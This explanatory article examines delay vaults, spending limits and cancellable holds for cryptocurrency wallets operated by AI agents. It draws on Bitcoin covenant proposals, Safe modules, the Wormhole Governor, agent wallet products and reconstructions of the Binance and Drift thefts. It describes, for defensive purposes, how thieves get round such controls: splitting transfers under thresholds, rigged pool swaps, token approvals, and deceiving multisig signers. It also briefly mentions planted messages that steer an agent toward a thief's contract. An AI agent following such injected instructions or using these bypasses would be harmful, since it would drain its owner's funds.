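Signing a transaction in advance means estimating its fee in advance, and a wrong estimate matters most in an emergency. Miners, who assemble the blocks, generally favour transactions that pay more for their size. Suppose a pre-signed recovery transaction pays 5 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per virtual byte, the unit of transaction size. If the network is busy and miners are accepting only transactions that pay 100 or more, the recovery may not confirm before the timelock ends. The owner can plan a way to add fees later, but must choose it when creating the vault, and a wallet set aside for fees might itself be lost or stolen.

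*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* notes that the owner also has to decide in advance how much each withdrawal will release, even though the owner's needs and bitcoin's price can both change quickly. If an owner splits $98,000 worth of bitcoin into fourteen vaults of $7,000 each, paying a $20,000 bill takes three vaults. If bitcoin's price then falls by a fifth, each vault releases only $5,600 worth, and the same bill takes four.

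Splitting the money is worthwhile anyway because it limits how much a thief can take. The owner of a pre-signed vault rarely knows the final payee at the time of the deposit, so withdrawals go first to a hot wallet, whose key is on an online device. A thief who has copied that key can wait for a legitimate withdrawal, which the watcher has no reason to stop, and take the coins when the timelock ends. If the agent in our example had $2,000 of instant float and the rest in a single vault, the thief would get $100,000. With fourteen vaults, releasing one exposes $9,000. Bishop stressed this kind of splitting for the same reason.

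### The proposed opcodes

OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY, or CTV, would replace key deletion with a rule that the network enforces. The coin's script would contain a hash of the permitted transaction, and only a transaction with the same destinations and amounts could spend the coin. The owner could recreate the transactions from a few settings instead of guarding signed copies. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) found that fees are easier to raise with CTV than with key deletion. But the amounts and destinations would still be fixed, so the vault would still need a hot wallet.

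CTV can also leave coins stuck forever. Chris Stewart pointed out that this happens when a coin can be spent only through a template with one input and the deposit is less than the template pays out. For example, a deposit of 0.99 bitcoin can't fund a transaction that must pay out 1 bitcoin. Stewart suggested templates with at least two inputs, so that the owner could make up the difference. Greg Maxwell, another developer, saw this risk as a reason to avoid this whole class of covenants.

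OP_VAULT, which O'Beirne and Sanders designed for vaults, would let the owner choose the payee and amount at withdrawal. To pay $20,000 from a $98,000 vault, the agent would sign a trigger transaction that puts $20,000 into the waiting period and returns $78,000 to the vault. The trigger would also fix a hash of the final payment, so a thief who waited for an honest withdrawal could send the money only to the payee already chosen or to the recovery address. Recovery would remain possible until the payment confirmed, even after the timelock had ended.

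The owner could also set the fee at the time of recovery and pay it with other coins. This lets an attacker broadcast a recovery with a very low fee to obstruct the owner's, so the proposal requires recovery transactions to be replaceable by ones that pay more.

The people who proposed OP_VAULT stopped promoting it in May 2025 in favour of OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY, a more general opcode that can also implement vaults, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *OP VAULT*. OP_CAT is even more general. It only joins two pieces of data, but O'Connor (2016) showed that, together with an opcode for checking signatures, it could reproduce the vault of Möser and colleagues. O'Connor's version was for Elements Alpha, a separate blockchain that already had both opcodes.

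None of the four appears to be active on Bitcoin in late 2026. CTV has come closest. In June, Stacked's *The first real soft-fork fight since Taproot* (2026) reported that CTV had activation software and a start date for the first time. According to Spark's *Bitcoin Vaults*, the proposed terms require 90% of miners to signal support between 30 March 2026 and 30 March 2027. Spark's undated *Bitcoin Covenant Activation* put miner support for CTV at 0% and found no activation software for OP_CAT. In November, Bitcoin Optech was still describing co-signers as a way to emulate covenants. For now, an owner who wants a Bitcoin vault has to use pre-signed transactions, many signers or co-signers.

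### A watcher that can recover but not steal

Pre-signed recovery transactions are useful to a watcher because they can only send the coins to the recovery address. The owner can give one to a monitoring service, which can broadcast it at any hour without waking anyone. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020), a separate paper from the 2016 proposal, explains that someone who steals the transaction from the service learns some addresses and amounts and can broadcast it early. The canceller of a Delay Modifier has more power, since it can also change the cooldown.

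An early broadcast still forces the owner into recovery and leaves the agent without its reserve until the owner rebuilds the vault. O'Beirne and Sanders describe a more limited role for the service. It receives only a rough filter of the coins to monitor and sends alerts, some of them false, while the owner handles any recovery. How reliable such services are, and what would make them act, is a separate problem.

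The watcher also has to distinguish honest withdrawals from thefts. In a hot-wallet design, the unvault transaction looks the same whoever broadcasts it, so the owner or agent has to announce honest withdrawals beforehand through a channel that a thief can't use. With OP_VAULT, the watcher could also compare the hash in the trigger with the announced payment.

### Frequent payments by an agent

The designers of these vaults had human savers and custodians in mind, and their work contains no measurements for AI agents, but the fees and delays give some idea of how well the vaults would suit an agent. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants*, a comparison of vault designs, reports that a full CTV cycle of deposit, trigger and withdrawal takes 368 virtual bytes across three transactions, which comes to 3,680 satoshis at 10 satoshis per virtual byte. An agent that made fifty payments a day through separate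 vaults would spend 184,000 satoshis a day on fees, and every payee would have to wait out the timelock.

A vault makes more sense as a reserve from which the agent refills its hot wallet, perhaps once a day. The agent could hold the pre-signed unvault transactions and request each refill a day before it needs the money. An intruder could broadcast all fourteen transactions at once, but a watcher would easily recognise that as abnormal.

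The small payments could then go over Lightning, a network that handles quick bitcoin payments without recording each one on the main ledger. Lightning Labs, which develops Lightning software, released tools for agents in early 2026 (Bitcoin Optech, 2026). The vault does not protect the instant float that the agent keeps on Lightning. An agent with bills in dollars also needs some extra float, because bitcoin's price may fall while it waits for a refill.

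## Which transfers should have to wait?

The Delay Modifier applies the same delay to payments of any size, so an agent that makes many small payments needs a rule for which transfers to hold. The rule can depend on the size of a transfer, the total that has recently left the account, whether the recipient or contract is new, and whether the transaction gives someone permission to withdraw later. Each of these criteria misses some thefts that another would catch.

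### One large transfer or many small ones

The simplest trigger is a size threshold on single transfers. It catches a thief who tries to take everything at once and an agent that misplaces a decimal point, since sending $50,000 instead of $50 will cross any sensible threshold. It doesn't catch anyone who knows the threshold and keeps each transfer below it.

Suppose an account holds $100,000 and delays every transfer of $1,000 or more. An intruder with the agent key sends 100 transfers of $999 and one of $100. None of the 101 transfers reaches the threshold, so the account is empty within minutes. The intruder pays $10.10 in network fees, at ten cents per transfer.

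A cumulative limit closes this gap by adding up recent transfers. If the account also delays any transfer that would take the 24-hour total above $2,000, the intruder can send two transfers of $999 and one of $2, and everything after that has to wait.

The 24-hour limit should count everything sent in the 24 hours before each new transfer. If the count restarts at midnight instead, a thief can take $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later. Cobo's *Spend limits*, part of the manual for an agent wallet, describes rolling windows of 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days. The longer windows help against a patient thief, who could otherwise take $2,000 a day for fifty days without causing a hold. Adding a 30-day limit of $15,000 would stretch that $100,000 theft to about six months.

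### The Wormhole Governor

The best-documented system that combines both limits protects Wormhole, a bridge that moves tokens between blockchains, rather than an agent's wallet. Nineteen companies, called Guardians, watch the blockchains and sign a message for each transfer, which the receiving blockchain accepts if at least 13 have signed. In February 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in Wormhole's contract on the Solana blockchain to create unbacked ether tokens, then moved them to Ethereum. *Update Governor whitepaper* (tbjump, 2023) cites this theft and warns that a bug on one blockchain could drain the whole bridge if transfers are unlimited and instantaneous.

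The Governor is an optional program that makes a Guardian wait before signing. Wormhole gave the first version only a daily limit for each blockchain, and later added a threshold for single transfers. A transfer above the threshold waits 24 hours and does not count toward the daily limit. A smaller transfer goes through immediately if it fits within the limit for the past 24 hours. If it doesn't fit, it waits until enough earlier transfers have dropped out of the 24-hour window or until 24 hours have passed, whichever comes first.

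The daily limit therefore doesn't cap how much can leave. Suppose the threshold is $1 million, the daily limit is $20 million, and a thief sends 100 transfers of $990,000 each. The first 20, totaling $19.8 million, go through immediately. The other 80 have to wait, but they all go through within a day unless the Guardians act.

The Governor runs by default. Wormhole's *Governor* explains that each Guardian has its own queue and can delete a transfer it judges fraudulent. If seven Guardians delete the same transfer, only twelve are left to sign, too few for it to go through. Thirteen Guardians can also agree to release an honest transfer early. According to tbjump, a Guardian who needs more time to investigate can reset the wait to 24 hours.

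The limits differ by blockchain and change often. Wormhole's *Core Security Assumptions*, updated in July 2026, gives no figures, but the release notes for the Guardians' software do. A release out by April 2026 raised Solana's limits back to $20 million a day and $1 million for a single transfer. An earlier release set the limits for Monad, a newer blockchain, at $5 million a day and $500,000 for a single transfer. Wormhole's *Releases* shows that the daily limits in late 2024 were $50 million for Solana and $100 million for Ethereum. A public dashboard displays each blockchain's limits and how much of its daily allowance is left.

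The Governor delayed only a small part of the money stolen from Drift in April 2026. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) lists two transfers that the Governor had delayed until late July, one of about 59 bitcoin tokens and one of about 558 ether tokens. The thieves had moved most of the money through Circle's transfer service instead, and by then they had about 130,000 ether in their own wallets.

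### When honest traffic fills the limit

A cumulative limit can hold innocent transfers because of what other people have sent. In *Proposal to increase Governor limits for Sei Blockchain*, a participant reported that the Governor was holding 1,717 transfers from Sei worth $7,083,474, while a reward campaign was encouraging people to move assets to Sei. The held transfers averaged about $4,100, far below the $100,000 threshold for a large transfer.

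Raising the limits helped only temporarily. *Wormhole Governor*, a proposal that Wormhole's contributors put up for discussion, reported that about ten blockchains were often close to their limits. It suggested that traders were sending the same money around in loops to profit from price differences, and that such loops could fill a limit of any size. Someone could also fill a limit on purpose, a risk that the Governor's designers had accepted from the start.

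The contributors proposed subtracting what comes into a blockchain from what goes out. For example, a trader who sends $400,000 out and back twelve times in a day uses $4.8 million of the allowance under the original rule and nothing under the new one. They tested the idea on seven days of past transfers, and no blockchain used more than 35% of its limit, whereas several had reached 100% under the original rule. They suggested that Guardians might even halve the limits. Wormhole (2024) adopted the change that June, but counts only selected stablecoins as inflows because other tokens' prices are too volatile.

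An agent that trades has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its wallet counts every sale as an outflow, exchanging the same $500 back and forth four times uses up a $2,000 allowance, even though almost nothing has left the wallet. Subtracting inflows would help, but the running total should never go below zero. Otherwise, a customer's $50,000 payment on Friday would let a thief take $52,000 on Saturday without a hold.

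Limits in dollars also need a reliable price for each token. The Governor uses the higher of a fixed minimum price and the latest one from CoinGecko, a price website, so a mistakenly low quote can't make a large transfer look small. It ignores tokens that are not on its list, which keeps out unreliable prices but lets those tokens leave freely. Similarly, if Cobo's agent wallet can't get a price for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the transfer proceed. It would be safer to hold any transfer that the wallet can't price, or to set the limit as a share of the agent's holding of that token.

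### New recipients, new contracts and token approvals

A rule that delays payments to new recipients holds up small thefts as well as large ones, since a thief usually wants the money sent to an address the agent has never paid. It would have delayed Lobstar Wilde's gift to a stranger. But it doesn't delay overpayments to a regular supplier, or payments to a supplier whose account a thief has taken over. It's also a nuisance for an agent that buys data from dozens of new sellers a day, so the owner may want to exempt the first $20, say, paid to each new recipient.

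The software must first find the real recipient. In a stablecoin payment, the account calls the token's contract, and the payee appears only in the data sent with that call. A rule based only on the address called would treat every USDC payment as going to the same familiar address.

A new-contract trigger delays the agent's first use of each contract, meaning a program on the blockchain. It catches attacks in which a planted message directs the agent to a thief's contract, perhaps one disguised as an investment service. It doesn't catch misuse of a contract the agent has already used, including the token contract itself, and this gap matters most for approvals.

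A rule based on transfer size would treat a token approval as a payment of zero, but the approved spender can then withdraw tokens by calling the token's contract directly. The owner's account takes no part in that withdrawal, so its code can delay only the approval.

Circle's *Custom policies*, the rules for its agent wallets, counts an approval toward the limit at its full amount when the agent submits it. A $50,000 approval uses as much of the limit as a $50,000 payment, and an unlimited approval exceeds any limit. A legitimate token swap counts only once, at the approval, so the agent has a reason to approve no more than it needs.

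Circle also warns that its contract allowlist checks the contract the agent calls, not the spender the agent approves. If the owner allows the USDC contract, the agent can approve any spender unless a separate recipient rule forbids it. None of the rules cancel existing approvals, so the owner should find and revoke old ones before relying on a limit.

Some approvals never appear as a transaction from the account. With Permit2, a contract that many trading applications use, the owner signs a message that lets another party withdraw tokens, and that party submits it. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* states that the company's agent wallet does not count such signatures toward its limit. A delay vault should either refuse to sign these messages or treat each one as a request that has to wait.

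### What agent wallets offer

Of five products for agents, only WAIaaS documents a delay that the owner can cancel. WAIaaS is open-source wallet software that the owner runs on their own machine. Wallet Guy's *4 Security Tiers for AI Agent Transactions* describes how WAIaaS sorts transactions into four tiers. Transactions in the lowest two tiers execute immediately, but the owner is notified of those in the second. Transactions in the third tier wait for a set time and then execute unless the owner cancels them, and those in the fourth need the owner's explicit approval.

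In the post's example, payments of up to $10 are instant, those up to $100 go through with a notification to the owner, and those up to $1,000 wait five minutes. Anything larger needs the owner's approval. Five minutes is enough time for an automated watcher or an owner with a phone in hand to respond, but not for an owner who is asleep.

Wallet Guy also recommends the delay tier for new contracts and recipients, and the approval tier for unlimited token approvals. The software can also limit transactions per hour. With a limit of ten, the theft in 101 transfers would take ten hours instead of a few minutes.

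The example also has a daily limit of $500, but the post doesn't explain what happens to a payment that exceeds it. This matters because, without a working daily limit, an intruder could empty the wallet $100 at a time, triggering only notifications. The limit also fits awkwardly with the delay tier, since a single $600 payment would fall in that tier but exceed the limit.

MetaMask's Agent Wallet uses approvals instead of delays. MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes a recommended setting, Guard Mode, in which the owner limits outflows over a rolling 24 hours. If a transaction would exceed the limit or involve an address outside the allowlists, the software pauses the job and sends the owner a request by email or phone. The agent can't continue until the owner approves or rejects the request, so the transaction doesn't go through if the owner never responds.

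MetaMask's limit counts transfers, deposits and exchanges of tokens. If the agent exchanges 10 USDC for ether and then the ether for another stablecoin, the wallet records an outflow of $20. The same kind of counting filled Wormhole's limits, but here the owner can approve the next transaction or a higher limit. Beast Mode, for people who want fewer interruptions, drops the outflow limit and the allowlists and requests approval only for transactions that look malicious or risky. The owner has to approve the switch to Beast Mode, but switching back to Guard Mode takes effect immediately.

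Cobo sells a wallet in which the agent proposes a plan and limits for each task, and the owner approves them before the task starts. According to Cobo (2026), the wallet rejects requests outside that agreement, and the owner can freeze all the agent's activity with one click. Cobo's *Policy engine* lists three outcomes for a request: allow it, deny it, or hold it for the owner's approval. The owner can require approval for transfers above a set amount. None of these outcomes delays a transfer for a set time and then executes it.

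Circle's wallet rejects any request that exceeds a limit. The owner can set limits per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets none, the agent can move up to 100 USDC a month. The limits cover only USDC and Circle's euro stablecoin, so an owner whose agent holds other tokens needs another control for them.

Coinbase also relies on caps. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* adds automatic screening that blocks high-risk transactions, but lists no timed hold.

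| Product | Limits on amounts | What happens above a limit | Cancellable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIaaS | Tiers by transfer size, with daily and monthly totals | By size, the transfer waits for a set time or for approval | Yes, 300 seconds in the example |
| MetaMask Agent Wallet, in Guard Mode | Rolling 24-hour total | The transfer waits for the owner's approval | None documented |
| Cobo Agentic Wallet | Per transfer, and rolling totals from 1 hour to 30 days | The wallet rejects the transfer, or holds it for approval above a review threshold | None documented |
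| Circle agent wallets | Per transaction, day, week and month | The wallet rejects the transfer | None documented |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Per session and per transaction | The wallet blocks the transfer | None listed |

An owner can still use any of these wallets to hold the money an agent can spend instantly, under the wallet's own limits, and refill it from a smart account with a Delay Modifier.

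### Exempting addresses the owner knows

An allowlist lets payments to regular suppliers skip the delay, but if new entries take effect immediately, an intruder who can edit the list can add their own address and withdraw at once.

One solution is to exempt an address only once it has been on the list for longer than the delay. *Withdrawal Delay*, a technical guide to holds at a cryptocurrency exchange, describes this rule for customers' accounts. With a 24-hour delay, an intruder who adds an address at 2 a.m. on Saturday and withdraws immediately still has to wait until 2 a.m. on Sunday.

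A more patient intruder could add the address on Saturday and wait until Sunday, when the address is old enough to be exempt and the intruder can withdraw the whole balance without a hold. The guide lists emails to the customer about a new delay and about a scheduled withdrawal, but none about a new address. A delay vault should therefore queue each addition to the allowlist as a request, so that a watcher sees it and the canceller can stop it before any money is at risk.

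The exemption can also have a limit. An example in Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* allows payments of up to 1 ether to any address and up to 2 ether to addresses on an allowlist. A delay vault could similarly let an agent pay a supplier's usual $5,000 invoice immediately but delay payment of a sudden one for $60,000. This limits the damage if the supplier is dishonest or a thief gets into the supplier's account.

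### Why token swaps need their own rule

A trading agent mostly makes swaps, which exchange one token for another, and a 24-hour wait would ruin most of them. But exempting all swaps would be unsafe because a thief can arrange one that gives the account nothing of value, instead of the equal value it would normally receive.

Many swaps go through a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets the price from the quantity of each. In a common design, every trade must leave the product of the two quantities unchanged, apart from fees. Anyone can create a token and a pool for it, and whoever supplied the pool's tokens can withdraw them later.

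Suppose a thief creates a token and opens a pool with 1,000,000 units of it and 100 USDC. Using the stolen agent key, the thief swaps the account's $98,000 in USDC for the new token. The account receives about 998,981 tokens, and the pool now holds 98,100 USDC and about 1,019 tokens. The thief then withdraws everything in the pool. The account has lost $98,000 without making a transfer to a stranger.

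Checking the value received doesn't help if the check uses the price from the same pool. After the swap, the pool's price is about $96 per token, so the account appears to own $96 million worth of tokens. Attackers used a false price in a similar way against Drift, which is a trading platform, not an agent's wallet. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that they inflated the price of a worthless token through manipulated trading, had Drift accept the token as collateral, and withdrew real assets.

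A swap should be exempt from the delay only if it is between tokens on the owner's list, at a price close to one from an independent source, and the proceeds return to the same account. Approving only well-known exchange contracts is not enough, because many of them can route a swap through any pool, including the thief's, and some let the caller send the proceeds elsewhere.

Any shortfall can then count toward the cumulative limit. If the agent swaps $20,000 in USDC for ether worth $19,900, the wallet records an outflow of $100, and the swap goes through at once. If a thief tries to drain the account through a series of slightly bad trades, twenty swaps that each lose $100 use up a $2,000 limit, and the next one has to wait.

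## What can get around or remove the delay?

A delay vault stops a theft only if the thief has to use the queue. Most accounts have other ways to send money, and anyone who can change the vault's settings may be able to shorten the wait or switch it off. The evidence for this comes from shared treasuries, an investment protocol, a trading platform and an exchange, not from wallets run by AI agents.

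### Routes that skip the queue

Optimism's guard does not delay module transactions, so Optimism requires every module on the Safe to be secure without the guard. Optimism's own modules each have a narrow function, and anyone who adds a new module has to consider whether a guard should delay its transactions.

The Delay Modifier has the opposite gap. It holds requests from the agent key, but the Safe's owners can still sign a transfer directly.

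| Way to move money out of the Safe | Does the Delay Modifier hold it? | Does Optimism's guard hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent key sends a request through the Delay Modifier | Yes | No, because the modifier is a module |
| The Safe's owners sign a transaction | No | Yes |
| Another module, enabled directly on the Safe, starts a transaction | No | No |
| A contract withdraws tokens under an earlier approval | No | No |

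The third row is easy to overlook. An owner might add a spending-limit module so that the agent can pay small bills immediately, but mistakenly type a limit of $50,000 instead of $500. The agent could then spend $50,000 without delay, however long the cooldown on the Delay Modifier.

In *[Discussion] Self-locked assets for individuals*, a post on the Safe project's forum, a solo investor worried about kidnappers wanted a seven-day delay on everything except swaps through approved contracts, so that nobody could use threats to get the money quickly. A delay module alone would not be enough, because the Safe's owners can remove it and then transfer the funds. The investor also doubted that a guard alone would work, because when a guard blocks a transaction, the network undoes everything that happened in it, including any record of when the wait began. Optimism avoids this by having someone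 schedule the transaction in a separate call first. The investor proposed using both. The guard would force everything except the approved swaps through the delay module, including any attempt to remove the module, and the module would keep the queue.

Combining a Delay Modifier with a guard that delays every Safe transaction can make cancelling too slow. If the Safe itself owns the modifier, cancelling a request takes a Safe transaction, which the guard also delays. Suppose both waits are 24 hours and an intruder queues a theft at 2 a.m. on Saturday. The owner signs the cancellation at 8 a.m., and it takes effect at 8 a.m. on Sunday, six hours after the theft could have gone through. The canceller therefore needs a way to skip the delay that works only for cancelling. An intermediate contract like the one ENS uses could own the modifier, pass cancellations on immediately and delay every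 other change.

Another forum member suggested a Safe whose only owner is an address nobody has the key to, so nobody could bypass the delay by signing as owner. A trader role could use approved contracts immediately, and an admin role could do anything, but only through the Delay Modifier. This would suit a trading agent, which would hold the trader role while a person held the admin role.

The trader role would probably need permission to approve tokens. Unless the owner also restricts who may receive an approval, an intruder could approve their own address to spend the tokens. The forum member mentioned that other modules could operate outside the roles, but each of those would be another way around the delay. If the person loses the admin key, the money can only ever leave through the approved contracts.

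Recovery features can also bypass a delay. In Optimism's version, the Safe names a fallback owner, who can challenge the other owners to prove they still control it. If they don't cancel the challenge within a set period, the fallback owner becomes the Safe's sole owner and the guard is removed. The period must be at least twice the delay, because the owners' reply is a transaction that also has to wait. With a 24-hour delay and a 48-hour period, the owners have at most 24 hours to notice the challenge and schedule a reply. If they are away for a week, a thief with the fallback owner's key can take all the funds in the Safe.

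Removing the guard can revive cancelled transactions, so Optimism advises moving the Safe's transaction counter, during recovery, past any cancelled transaction whose signatures are still valid. The Safe's fallback owner should be an account that can batch actions, so that the takeover and the counter change happen together.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

Even if every route passes through the queue, a thief who can set the cooldown to zero doesn't have to wait. The usual defence is to apply changes that tighten the rules immediately and hold changes that loosen them for the length of the existing delay.

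IPOR's *Timelocks and Execution Delays* describes the delays in IPOR Fusion, software that runs investment vaults for many depositors. The delays apply to changes in a vault's rules, while depositors can withdraw immediately. IPOR recommends a 14-day delay for the owner role and uses three days as its example for the role that configures the vault. An administrator can lengthen a delay immediately, but to shorten one, including their own, they must announce the change and wait out the delay that already applies to them.

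An administrator could try to remove someone's delay by revoking their role and granting it again without one. IPOR prevents this by setting a minimum delay for each role, which the owner can lower only after the usual 14-day wait. The minimum doesn't apply to people who already hold the role until the owner grants it to them again. An owner who doesn't do this may wrongly believe that a delay is in force.

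A thief might instead give a new key an important role. IPOR recommends that a new owner key wait 14 days before it can act, and it also protects that waiting period. If the current period is *D* days and somebody wants to cut it to *d*, the change takes effect after

wait = max(5, *D* − *d*)

days. Cutting the period from 14 days to three takes 11 days, and the new key then waits three more, which makes 14. Cutting it from 14 to 12 takes five days, and the key then waits 12, for a total of 17. A thief can never get a new key working sooner by shortening the period first. Lengthening the period also takes five days, an exception to the rule that tightening is immediate.

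The owner of an agent's vault should delay changes that loosen its controls, such as lowering the cooldown, raising the instant float, adding to the allowlist, adding a module or removing a canceller. None of these changes moves money, so a watcher who checks only amounts would see a request for zero dollars and might ignore it.

If the cooldown can be raised immediately but lowered only after the existing delay, an intruder with the settings key could raise it to ten years, and the owner would have to wait ten years to undo the change. The intruder couldn't take the money but could demand a ransom. A maximum delay fixed in the code, such as the 30 days in Compound's contract, prevents this.

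One of IPOR's examples weakens the protection by giving a multi-signature wallet no delay, for emergencies, while a single key or an automated program in the same role has a two-day delay. An attacker who controls the multi-signature wallet, or deceives enough of its signers, can then change the configuration immediately. An agent's vault would be safer if emergency keys could cancel requests and freeze payments but never loosen a rule.

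IPOR does not delay the automated operator that moves a vault's money between investments, because the operator can act only within limits set by roles that are themselves delayed. The same reasoning supports letting a trading agent make approved swaps at once, but only if those limits are hard to change, which depends on who holds the keys that change them. The agent must not have access to the canceller key or to any key that can change the vault's settings. IPOR similarly advises giving cancellers no other role and keeping their keys separate from the owner's.

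### When the private key outranks the code

Many agents already use an ordinary Ethereum account. EIP-7702, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal adopted in a 2025 upgrade, lets whoever has the account's private key add program code to it without moving the money. The key holder signs an authorization that names a contract, and the network stores a pointer to that contract in the account. Anyone who then calls the account runs the contract's code, which can use everything the account owns. The pointer stays until the key holder signs another authorization, naming a different contract or none.

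A delay contract attached to the agent's account doesn't protect it the way a delay on a Safe would if the agent keeps the original key. The attached code runs when somebody calls the account, but anyone with the key can still send an ordinary transfer to someone else without running that code. They can also sign an authorization that removes the code. If the intruder in the Saturday theft had copied this key, they could have taken the whole $100,000 at 2 a.m., whatever cooldown the attached contract set.

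The Safe Foundation considers the main difference from a regular smart account to be that the key keeps its power. It adds that the key can sign messages as well as transactions, so a thief could also use it to sign Permit2-style approvals.

It is safer to keep the money in an account that has no private key of its own, such as a Safe. If the owner has to keep the old address, perhaps because customers already pay into it, the owner should store the original key offline and give the agent a more limited key that the attached code recognises. Anyone who has the original key can still take everything, so the owner has to protect that key as carefully as the money.

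A change to Ethereum might eventually remove this weakness. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft proposal, describes a way to disable the original key. The network would then reject the key's transactions and EIP-7702 authorizations. Contracts that check signatures themselves would still accept its signatures, including token contracts that let an owner approve a withdrawal by signed message, so a thief with the disabled key could still take some tokens without waiting. *EIP-7851* leaves that gap to a separate proposal.

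### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves used EIP-7702 in part of a theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's hot wallets pay out customers' withdrawals, so they differ from an agent's wallet in scale and purpose.

According to Binance's *Security Incident Update*, the first findings suggest that an attacker compromised an engineer's laptop, reached a program on the company's servers and submitted unauthorized withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that a private key had leaked. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026), citing blockchain analysts and a statement by Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, reported that most of the theft took around 20 minutes and that the transfers did not pass through the normal approval controls.

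Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, found that the attacker used EIP-7702 on at least one address and ordinary transfers on others. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a blog post based on the public ledger, authorizations bearing one wallet's own signature attached the attacker's contract to that wallet at 20:20 UTC. About four minutes later, a single call to the wallet moved out 167,464 ether, about 1.6 billion of the stablecoin USDT and dozens of other tokens. A second wallet sent about 28,000 ether to the same recipient in an ordinary transfer.

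EIP-7702 made the theft faster because one transaction could move more than 60 kinds of token. The attacker could have stolen the tokens without it, as the second wallet's transfer shows, but did need the wallets' signatures. That fits Binance's statement that no key had leaked, because someone who can make a company's systems sign transactions does not need to copy the key.

If a wallet company holds an agent's private key, an intruder who takes over the agent's login may be able to bypass a delay the owner attached through EIP-7702. The delay holds only as long as the company's signing service refuses to sign ordinary transfers and new authorizations for that login, so it depends on the company's software rather than on the blockchain.

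The attacker's batch contained 50 authorizations with consecutive transaction numbers. Onchain Diary points out that the batch would also have invalidated any waiting transaction the wallet had signed with an earlier number. The owner of an ordinary account therefore can't count on a rescue transaction signed in advance.

### How thieves took over Drift

In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift by tricking the people who controlled its settings into signing, without stealing a key or exploiting a bug in its contracts. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the public ledger and Drift's timeline.

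A five-member Security Council controlled Drift's settings through a multi-signature wallet on the Solana blockchain. At the time of the theft, any two members could approve a change. The wallet's timelock was set to zero, so approved changes took effect immediately.

The attacker began preparing on 11 March by creating 750 million CVT tokens, then traded them back and forth to build a price history near $1. Meanwhile, they sent council members misleading requests for signatures, and two members had signed by 23 March. A signed Solana transaction normally expires if nobody submits it within minutes, but the attacker used durable nonces, an offline-signing feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely.

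The council then replaced a member and moved to a new configuration, which made those signatures useless. BlockSec dates the move to 27 March, though published accounts differ. By 30 March the attacker had two valid signatures again. BlockSec suggests the move may have helped the attacker, because signers expect administrative requests during a handover.

On 1 April, Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, at around 16:05 UTC, the attacker submitted two transactions in quick succession. The first proposed a new administrator and added one approval, and the second added the other approval and executed the change. As administrator, the attacker made Drift accept CVT as collateral, replaced CVT's price source with one they controlled, and relaxed the withdrawal limits. They then deposited the overvalued CVT and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

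More than a week passed between the first signatures and the theft, but that did not protect Drift. Anyone could see the durable nonce accounts on the ledger, but there was no public queue where someone could see the pending change of administrator and question it. A delay has to start when the request becomes public, not when someone signs it, and the Delay Modifier works this way. If an intruder tricks an agent into signing a request in March and submits it in April, the full cooldown starts in April.

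### What a delay would have changed at Drift

If the council's wallet had had a 24-hour timelock, the change of administrator would have waited in the queue until about 16:05 UTC on 2 April. BlockSec argues that this delay would have given Drift time to identify and block the change. The other three members, who had not signed, could have asked why an unfamiliar address was about to take control.

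The delay would not have prevented the deception, though. Two members had already approved the change, apparently believing it was something else, and might have told their colleagues it was routine. The request would have shown a new administrator's address but no sum of money. The attacker had valid signatures by 30 March, so could also have chosen when to start the delay, perhaps late on a Friday. To stop the change, someone with the power to cancel it would still have had to read the queue and understand the request.

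A timelock on the council's wallet would also have delayed only that one step. Once the attacker was administrator, they no longer needed the council, so the changes to the collateral, the price source and the withdrawal limits would have taken effect immediately. The timelock would not have delayed the 31 withdrawals either, because they were ordinary operations that did not go through the council.

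A second delay, in the trading platform itself, could have postponed the later changes. BlockSec notes that the withdrawal limits would have constrained a theft on this scale if the attacker hadn't been able to relax them. If loosening those limits had also taken 24 hours, the attacker could have taken only what the existing limits allowed during that time. But Drift would have needed a way to stop the attacker that didn't depend on the administrator, such as a separate group that could pause withdrawals.

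Cancelling the takeover might not have ended the attack either. When the council changed, the attacker had already lost one set of signatures and had replaced it within about three days. The council would have had to find out which members the attacker had deceived, and how, before it approved anything else.

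## How much theft does a delay prevent?

A delay prevents a theft only if someone notices the queued transfer and cancels it before the cooldown ends. No published study seems to have measured how often that happens with wallets run by AI agents. The best available answer combines a simple model with evidence from exchanges, a blockchain bridge and banks.

### A model of one attempted theft

Suppose an intruder with the agent key tries to take everything. They spend the instant float at once and queue a request for the rest. Over many such attempts, the average loss is

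expected loss = *h* + (*V* − *h*)(1 − *a* × *q*)

where *V* is the account's balance and *h* is the instant float. The chance that a watcher is active at all is *a*, and *q* is the chance that an active watcher notices the transfer and cancels it in time.

To calculate *q*, we have to assume something about how long noticing takes. A simple choice is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of noticing in the next minute stays the same however long the request has been waiting. If the average time to notice and cancel is *m* and the cooldown is *T*, then

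*q* = 1 − exp(−*T* / *m*)

This example uses the $100,000 account with a $2,000 float, and assumes a watcher who is active 90% of the time and takes an average of four hours to notice and cancel a theft. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. A five-minute hold, like the one in the WAIaaS example, gives a *q* of about 2% and an expected loss of about $98,200. A one-hour hold raises *q* to 22% and lowers the expected loss to $80,500. With a one-day hold, *q* is 99.8% and the expected loss is $12,000.

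A three-day hold would lower the expected loss only to $11,800. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that no watcher is active, and in this model a longer hold doesn't change that. Making the watcher more reliable helps much more. With a one-day hold, raising *a* to 99% cuts the expected loss to about $3,200, while lowering it to 50% raises the loss to $51,100.

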